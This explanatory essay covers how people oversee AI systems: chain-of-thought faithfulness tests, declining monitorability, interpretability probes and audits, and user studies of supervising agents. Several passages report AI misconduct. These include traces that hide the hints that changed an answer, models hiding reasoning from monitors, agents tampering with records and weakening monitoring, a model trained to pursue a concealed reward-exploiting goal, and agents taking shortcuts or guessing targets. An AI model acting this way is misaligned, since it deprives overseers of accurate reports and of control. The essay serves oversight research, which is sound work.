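Another approach is to make the wording match the system's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting cases from their data in which the model's wording was unsure and its internal probability low, or its wording sure and its probability high. In those cases, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not provide a better one. Matching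 the wording to the system's confidence would be more useful to an overseer who can pass doubtful cases to an expert.

Romeo and Conti describe two less successful attempts. In a 2023 study, a choice of explanation formats did not significantly improve people's ability to detect wrong recommendations, and in a 2025 study, feedback meant to correct people's level of trust did not help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Interventions improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results may not apply to radiologists, whose professional experience Romeo and Conti consider the most important protection against automation bias.

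## Does the explanation match what the system did?

An explanation can also mislead a careful reader by being wrong about what the system did. Suppose the hospital replaces its referral-letter tool with a language model that writes a reasoning trace before it marks each letter urgent or routine. One letter describes mild knee pain and mentions that the patient's son sits on the hospital's board. The trace discusses the patient's age and symptoms, and the model marks the letter urgent. If the model would have marked the letter routine without the sentence about the son, the trace omits the fact that changed the decision.

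### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the process that produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. The trace about the knee may be plausible, but it is unfaithful. A trace that gave the son's position as the reason would be faithful but implausible, and much more useful to the coordinator, who would overrule the mark at once. A developer who trains a model to write convincing traces may therefore be working against the overseer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also distinguishes faithfulness from validity, since a trace can accurately describe bad reasoning.

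If a trace points to a sentence about crushing chest pain, the coordinator can confirm that the letter is urgent whether or not the model used that sentence. She needs the trace to be faithful when she wants to know how the model reached its decision, for instance to catch favouritism or to predict how the model will treat the next letter about a board member's relative.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) puts the idea mathematically. Let P be the prompt, C the trace (researchers usually call it a "chain of thought") and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so through the trace, along the path P → C → A. A trace is complete if the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer to someone who has read the trace:

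I(A; P | C) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the knee case it is well above zero, because someone who had read the trace could still predict the mark better by looking for the sentence about the son. Besides completeness, the paper requires the trace to play a causal role in producing the answer, because a trace could contain all the relevant information even if the model did not use it.

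### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause themselves. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer, and pick out the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should acknowledge it. The faithfulness rate is

(switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switched answers)

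In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. When this training made models exploit hints more often, the models acknowledged doing so in their traces less than 2 percent of the time.

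In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the main test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a weak predictor of its score.

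DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. The increase doesn't mean the model had become more faithful, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The provider may also have updated the model.

Young's own results also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The main judge, another language model, assessed whether the trace relied on the hint. A second method first accepted any trace with telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. The two methods gave these rates for the hints that added text to the question:

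| Hint | Main judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

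The gap is largest for the professor hint. Almost every trace seems to have mentioned the professor, but the judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. In the other half, the model might typically note the opinion, work through the question and give the professor's answer as if it had reached it independently. This is still far more useful to an overseer than a trace that doesn't mention the opinion at all. A coordinator who reads that the model noticed the son's position knows what to check, even if the trace then gives a medical reason for the mark.

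Another weakness of the hint test is that a model unsure of its original answer might have switched without the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. Results also depend on how researchers give the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a cue's position, and how directly it stated a preference, affected what the trace disclosed. A hospital therefore can't apply a faithfulness rate from a multiple-choice test to referral letters.

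Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found models that answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Each answer may come with a reasonable-looking trace, but the two answers can't both be right. An overseer can run the same kind of check without access to the model's internals.

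### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test is too harsh. They say a trace has to leave things out because it compresses a very complicated computation into a few sentences, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without misreporting anything.

They first ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80 percent of the traces as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20 percent of the traces in many of the settings they tried, and for 60 percent in one. They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly through a trace that never mentioned the hint.

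In the knee case, the sentence about the son might lead the model to describe the pain as more serious, and that description might lead it to mark the letter urgent. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint's influence could build up as a subtle bias throughout a trace, or be concentrated in how the model frames the question or weighs the evidence. The trace would contain part of the cause, but the coordinator still would not know about the favouritism. Whether the trace contains part of the cause therefore matters more to a theory of explanation than to her.

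Zaman and Srivastava also had each model write many traces for the same question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90 percent with 16 traces. They take the rise in this chance as k grows as evidence that much apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. However, if one trace in ten mentioned the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent traces would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. The result is therefore compatible with a model that leaves the hint out of the great majority of its traces, and a coordinator normally sees only one trace.

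The result suggests that she could have the model process a doubtful letter 16 times and search all the traces for reasons that should not count. This would not work for every influence, since extra traces made little difference when the hint was in a tag or a visual pattern.

### When a model needs its written reasoning

A model may also settle on an answer before its reasoning trace reaches it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine open-weight models to estimate when each had committed to an answer. The most common mismatch was a trace that continued with more reasoning steps after that point. Those later steps might be correct and even help a reader check the answer, but they don't show how the model arrived at it.

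*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found a model's reasoning trace tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. Similarly, the steps someone writes down while multiplying two long numbers are a better record of how they did it if they needed the paper, since someone who can multiply them in their head may write down anything or nothing.

This is one reason to separate faithfulness from monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A trace can omit most of the computation and still show that an agent is about to delete the wrong files.

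*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, measures this by giving traces to a monitor, which is itself a language model, and multiplying two rates:

(share of bad behaviour the monitor flags) × (share of acceptable behaviour it leaves alone)

A monitor that flags 80 percent of bad behaviour and leaves 90 percent of acceptable behaviour alone scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. The study found that monitors did better when they could read the trace than when they saw only the model's actions, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor. These monitors were software that can read every word, so a coordinator with two minutes per letter would probably benefit much less from a longer trace.

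### How much do traces still reveal?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) called visible reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety but warned that it might be fragile. The evidence since then has mostly supported the warning.

As recently as March 2026, the evidence was fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The best frontier model succeeded 15.4 percent of the time. A model that can't control how it writes its reasoning when asked seems unlikely to be able to disguise that reasoning, though the test measures this only indirectly.

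By November, OpenAI's researchers expected reasoning traces to become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its trace. In an earlier result, from March, a small open model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both findings can hold if the effect depends on the type of training, but the March result is no longer much reassurance about newer models.

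In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence on how perplexity affects monitorability and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable, so they can't easily avoid the loss of monitorability.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in models tested before release. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. One measure was the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing out its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026),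 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

We can't directly convert time spent on mathematics into time spent reading letters. Still, a coordinator can probably judge most referral letters in less than six minutes, so a current model may be able to mark them without writing out any reasoning. The trace for a short, routine decision is therefore likely to be a poor guide to what the model did, even though such traces are the easiest for a busy overseer to read.

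Traces can still be useful. 凤凰网科技 reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's agents remained transparent when they tried to tamper with their own records and weaken internal monitoring. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one trace that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. An overseer has less reason to treat a model's reasoning as a private record once it takes account of a reader. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's statement, in its documentation for Astra, that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

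Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for traces that are informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less revealing, and monitoring improved in all three. But a trace can be informative about the output without giving its cause. "The knee pain sounds serious" predicts "urgent" well even if the model wrote it because of the patient's son. The hint test would be worth running on models trained this way.

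### What a summary leaves out

Many overseers never see the trace. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to give users a summary instead. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting exact traces as a safety issue, because others can use a model's outputs to copy its capabilities.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared summaries with the underlying reasoning. The summaries were several times shorter, and one presented a hedged recollection as a definite value. Such a change could easily mislead an overseer. If the model wrote that a patient was "possibly" taking blood thinners and the summary left out "possibly", the coordinator would lose her best reason to check the patient's record.

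A summary can also omit the influence that matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that an improper influence appears in 70 percent of traces and the summariser keeps it in half of those. The overseer then sees it in only 35 percent of cases. When it is missing from a summary, she can't tell whether the trace left it out, the summariser dropped it or there was no such influence.

Young found that models often mentioned the hint in the trace but left it out of the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the traces mentioned it, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers shown to the user. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its answers. A coordinator who saw only that model's answers would have had no sign of the hint.

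Reading everything is not a realistic alternative. Palod and colleagues also found that people rated traces and summaries the least helpful displays for understanding how the model reached its answer. A sensible arrangement would show the coordinator the summary and keep the full trace for software monitors and for auditors investigating a complaint. If the developer withholds the trace from the hospital, it would have to run those checks itself, and the hospital would have to trust the results.

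### The diamond in the vault

These methods all depend on text that the model writes. Interpretability researchers instead try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, which might reveal facts that its outputs don't mention. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the basic difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system operates the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Its owners choose a sequence if the predicted video shows the diamond in place. But a thief could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still showed the diamond in place, and the owners would approve the sequence of actions that led to the theft.

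To predict the video accurately, the system may have had to represent the theft somewhere in its internal state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call this kind of information latent knowledge. The owners would like to obtain it by asking the system whether the diamond is still there.

They could train a "reporter", an additional piece of software that reads the system's internal state and answers such questions. They would train it on cases in which they knew whether the diamond was there. The difficulty is that two quite different reporters would do equally well in training:

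- A direct translator finds the system's own representation of the diamond and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

The reporters disagree only when the video misleads people. The owners don't have correct answers for those cases, which is why they need the reporter. They could hire better investigators to label some harder cases, but a human simulator could learn to predict the investigators' conclusions. The same problem would then arise with thefts that the investigators can't detect.

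Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways of favouring the direct translator, and for each one they could imagine a case in which it failed. They reject any method that breaks down in even one plausible case. This standard is very demanding, and a method that usually worked might be well worth having. Their argument also assumes that the system represents the theft. If software has learned nothing that distinguishes a bleed from an artefact, no reporter can extract that distinction.

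### Probes

The simplest practical reporter is a probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula that estimates from the activations whether something is true.

To build one for the referral letters, researchers would first need examples with known answers. They could run each letter with and without any mention of the patient's connections and record whether the mark changed. Next, they would save the activations from one layer, h, and find the weights w and constant b that best predict those changes:

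p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and p is the estimated probability that a connection affected the mark. Finally, they would test the probe on letters they had not used to build it.

A probe takes little compute to run on every letter, but when the problem it detects is rare, most of its flags may be wrong. Suppose connections improperly affect 10 of every 1,000 marks, and the probe detects 90 percent of these and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 9 affected letters and about 50 unaffected ones, so only about 15 percent of its flags will be right. Even so, the coordinator could find nine of the ten bad marks by checking about 59 letters instead of 1,000.

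A successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. The activations might encode that a letter mentions a board member even if the mention has no effect on the mark. To test whether it has an effect, researchers can change the activations along the direction the probe identifies and see whether the mark changes.

Probes also face the vault problem. Researchers can only label influences they know how to detect, and a probe that works on those may fail on others. Like a human simulator, it could have learned to recognise letters in which a reader would suspect favouritism.

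### Features

Feature-based methods don't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. They are based on the view that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, the units whose outputs make up its activations. If so, the network must spread each concept over many neurons, and a single neuron will respond to several unrelated things.

Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few items from a long list:

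h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations called a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and using many features at once, so most of the f's are zero for any given text.

The features have no names at first, so a researcher, or more often another language model, labels each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. If the passages all mention influential relatives, the label might be "family connections". The researcher can then turn the feature up or down and check whether the model's output changes as expected from the label.

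This last step matters because a label is an explanation, and it can be plausible without matching what the feature does. A feature that is most active on mentions of influential relatives might also respond, more weakly, to any mention of a job title. Someone who had read only the strongest examples would misjudge what it does on an ordinary letter. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so some of the computation may not appear in any feature.

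### Looking for a planted flaw

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether such tools help people find a problem they have not been told about. They trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal. The model learned to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scores models' answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model.

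Three of the teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal.

The result is encouraging for auditors with deep access, but it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools helped. The three successful teams could also search the documents that had taught the model its goal, which a hospital that rents a model would not have. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an overseer at work rarely knows.

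*Would this change your answer?* found less favourable evidence. It judged explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt and checking the effects. Interpretability tools did not improve the explanations, and the result was the same for a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on. The tools may be more useful when searching for a single serious flaw than when explaining many everyday choices.

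### Would readable neurons be enough?

Auditors would have less need for sparse autoencoders if most neurons had one main function each. They could examine the neurons directly instead of an approximation of them, which would remove one possible source of error. They would still have to check that each neuron's label was right.

A model's decision also depends on many neurons together. If a mark depended on 20 neurons, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of being readable, the chance that all 20 were readable would be about 12 percent (0.9²⁰). An auditor may not need to read all of them, since one neuron that responds to family connections could be enough to raise suspicion. But if she read 19 and found nothing suspicious, she still could not conclude that the decision was fair.

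A list of active neurons, even accurately labeled, would help the coordinator little. "Family connections: active" might just mean that the model had read the sentence about the son. The hospital could make better use of the signal by having software delete that sentence and run the letter again. If the mark changed from urgent to routine, the coordinator could overrule the urgent mark without understanding neurons.

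## What must a person see to oversee an agent that works through many steps?

Deleting a sentence from a letter and running the model again works because the model makes one decision about each letter. An agent may take dozens of actions before it delivers a result, and a mistake in any of them can make the result wrong. The person's request rarely settles every choice, so the agent fills the gaps with its own assumptions. The overseer has often gone to do something else while the agent works, and comes back to a finished answer and a long log.

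Suppose a parent asks an agent how much the family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they went four times a year. Ticket prices vary by day and are different for Washington State residents. The parent has not said which days the family would go or where they live, so the agent has to make assumptions about both. If it replies with only the saving, the parent cannot tell what it assumed.

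### Errors in a long log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used this task in the first of three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent needs their approval before it does anything irreversible.

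Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. The outcome was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts at a task involving an aquarium.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, although the basket in the browser held only two.

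Nine of the twelve found the log too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Some saw a warning sign but did not act on it, including one who noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

What counted as an error also depended partly on the person. One participant, seeing that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes, decided that five were enough. That is a sensible decision for a dinner party, but a person can make it only if they know a recipe is missing.

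### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A display with citations gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A checklist showed the requirements the answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, with the agent's assumptions below them. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They could open the full log at any time.

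| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People with the checklist caught the most errors and rejected no right answers, so they were not just more suspicious. But they also spent about a third longer on each task and opened the full log more often, and this extra effort may have helped as much as the checklist did.

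Each percentage in the first column comes from only 23 judgments. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 59 percent for the flowchart and from about 45 to 81 percent for the checklist. The researchers also used different tasks for each display, so the checklist may have had the easier errors.

### Why a sensible plan is reassuring

The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves, and two others wrote that the steps seemed logical.

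A sensible plan for the aquarium task is to look up the day prices, look up the annual pass, multiply and subtract. The agent would follow that plan whether it found the child's price or made one up, so the plan is very weak evidence about the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plan looks sensible in 95 percent of runs with a right answer and 90 percent of runs with a wrong one. If half of all answers are right, seeing a sensible plan raises the chance that the answer is right from 50 to about 51 percent.

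Seeing the process still helps an overseer notice a missing step. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, a check the task required. But a flowchart that includes the step "find child's price" looks the same however badly the agent carried out that step. Similarly, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan in advance can't catch a mistake in the details of one action.

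Removing the process altogether caused other problems. Some people couldn't tell how the items in the checklist fitted together. When eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the original log came first on average, even though people had complained about its length.

### More confidence, no more errors caught

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on an item opened the relevant passage and screenshot, which linked to the website. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

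Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, which is a difference of two judgments out of 48. The reported averages are detailed enough to work out where those two came from:

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence on accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence on accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

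People caught exactly as many errors with the new interface as with the ordinary log. With the ordinary log, they were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. An organisation could have used the difference to decide which answers to check again.

The study is too small for firm conclusions. The confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The interval for the effect on how confident people were when they missed an error barely excludes zero, and it was calculated as if each judgment were independent, although the same people made several. People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but that difference could also be due to chance. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which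 may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. In the pizza case, a line reading "three items in the basket" would have had a tick because the log recorded three items. Such a checklist can reveal a gap that the agent acknowledged, such as a price it could not find, but it repeats anything false the agent recorded in a form that looks like an independent check.

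### Checks that could not have found the error

People can also actively check an agent's work and still miss the error because they check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the compulsory tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

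They fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They checked beyond the test result in 65 of the 71 cases, but looked into a risk specific to the task in only 40. Their checking produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects in other ways.

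One task shows how specific a check had to be. The agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge might miss it.

After seeing their results from the first three tasks, people fixed 51 percent of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28 percent. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better and more often understood what they found. This fits the earlier evidence that feedback helps, though people may also have improved through practice. A visible failure seems to have had a brief effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and only six people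 contributed to the second figure.

### What developers look at and what they skip

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers put much of their effort in before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must not delete, revised its plan and broke large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards, some read every line, especially when the code had to fit into an existing system, but many relied on shortcuts:

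- They treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done. The agent may have departed from the plan, or followed it badly.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Silent defects are exactly the ones that pass.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes. This can reveal a missing file but not a refund with the wrong sign.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

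One developer felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but two agents can make the same mistake, just as two radiologists and three programs can all miss the same bleed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. That seems fair, but whether a shortcut is safe depends on which errors it can't detect. Developers also needed help that the tools did not supply. They found it hard to understand code they had not written, and after each fix they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed other parts too.

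Skimming was less dangerous on small tasks because the agent had less room to go wrong. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to agents that work for hours on a single task, where an early assumption can affect everything that follows.

### A right answer by the wrong method

In the Microsoft studies, the process made wrong answers look right. Fieldwork in a biology laboratory shows the opposite problem, a result that looks right until someone examines the process. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describe a team that tests how well coding agents do ordinary laboratory analysis. (Passi also worked on the developer study, so the two are not fully independent.)

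In one test, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those averages across the group. Instead, it used data from only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

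A flowchart with a box labelled "average across flies" would have hidden this error, because it would have looked the same whether or not the agent took the shortcut. A table with one row per fly would probably have exposed it at once, because all the rows would have been identical.

The lead researcher used a similar cue in another test, in which the agent had to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase. If the lines on the plot do not alternate, something has already gone wrong. He could check this in seconds without reading any code.

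Even this cue misses some errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent passes data between them without allowing for this, every label moves by one video frame, and the plot still looks plausible. Someone would have to compare a few labels with the video to notice the error.

Reading everything an agent writes is a poor way to oversee it. Passi and Singh describe a run in which five agents together worked out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, and the reader might still not know why the agents had changed course.

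### Approving, watching and auditing

An overseer can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent live or audit its work afterwards. These give access to different knowledge:

| | What the person can know | What is hard to know | In the aquarium task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the agent is about to do, and perhaps whether it can be undone | Whether the actions add up to what the person wanted | She can refuse to buy the passes, but "open ticket page" tells her nothing about the child's price |
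| Watching live | When the agent changes its plan, gets stuck or makes a choice nobody asked for | Which of many fast steps will matter later | She may see it leave the residency box unticked, if she is looking at that moment |
| Auditing afterwards | The whole result, and whether it agrees with the sources | Which choices the agent made without recording them | She can compare every price with the website, but can't undo a purchase |

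Approval and live monitoring are most useful for actions that can't be undone. Auditing is better for catching errors that appear only in the finished work, such as a total that ignores refunds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that if an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the person is being notified and has no control.

Many organisations still let agents take only a few steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, which found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

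### How often people approve

Permission requests let a person stop an action, but recent data suggest that people seldom do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

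If the testers refused 3 percent of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. That would mean they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent, but approved so readily that this ability hardly helped. The estimate is rough because it combines two groups of people. The testers also had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own files, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that it is better than constant requests but points out that it would still let the other 11 percent through.

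People examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. A plan may be easier to judge because the person can compare it with what they want, while a single command can be hard to connect to any goal. Plans may also need changing more often, so the higher rejection rate does not show that people are better at catching errors in them.

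Users approve individual actions less often as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The share of turns in which people interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent. That may be right, but the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

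Overseeing an agent remains difficult even when people set rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote beforehand blocked fewer actions that overstepped the agent's task than approving each action or having a model review them. People had explicitly approved most of the oversteps.

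An agent's request for approval can also omit the fact that would make someone refuse it. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A request to delete a job with a long reference number would have looked routine, so the user also needed to know that the agent had guessed which job was theirs.

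### What a display should show

Assumptions belong near the top of the display, together with the alternatives the agent passed over. People in the Microsoft studies praised the lists of assumptions, and two of the twelve in the second study used them to find errors. For the aquarium task, a useful summary might look like this:

| Item | Status | Check it at |
|---|---|---|
| Adult day price | Found | Aquarium's ticket page |
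| Child's day price | Not found, so the agent estimated it | Aquarium's ticket page |
| Residency | Not stated. The agent assumed the family lives outside Washington | Residency box on the ticket page |
| Days of the visits | Not stated. The agent used one weekday price for all four | Aquarium's price calendar |

The parent can correct the last two lines from her own knowledge in a few seconds. Reading about the agent's reasoning would not let her do that. The agent could also ask her about residency before it starts. People in the first study liked such questions, especially when they were grouped together, but an agent that asked about every small choice would become a burden. It makes sense for the agent to ask about the assumptions that could change the answer most and list the others.

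Information the agent could not find needs its own label. One participant preferred the checklist because the flowchart and citations made results look certain even when the agent had failed to find something. "Not found" should also look different from "contradicted", because missing information is a reason to search further, while a contradiction is a reason to reject the answer.

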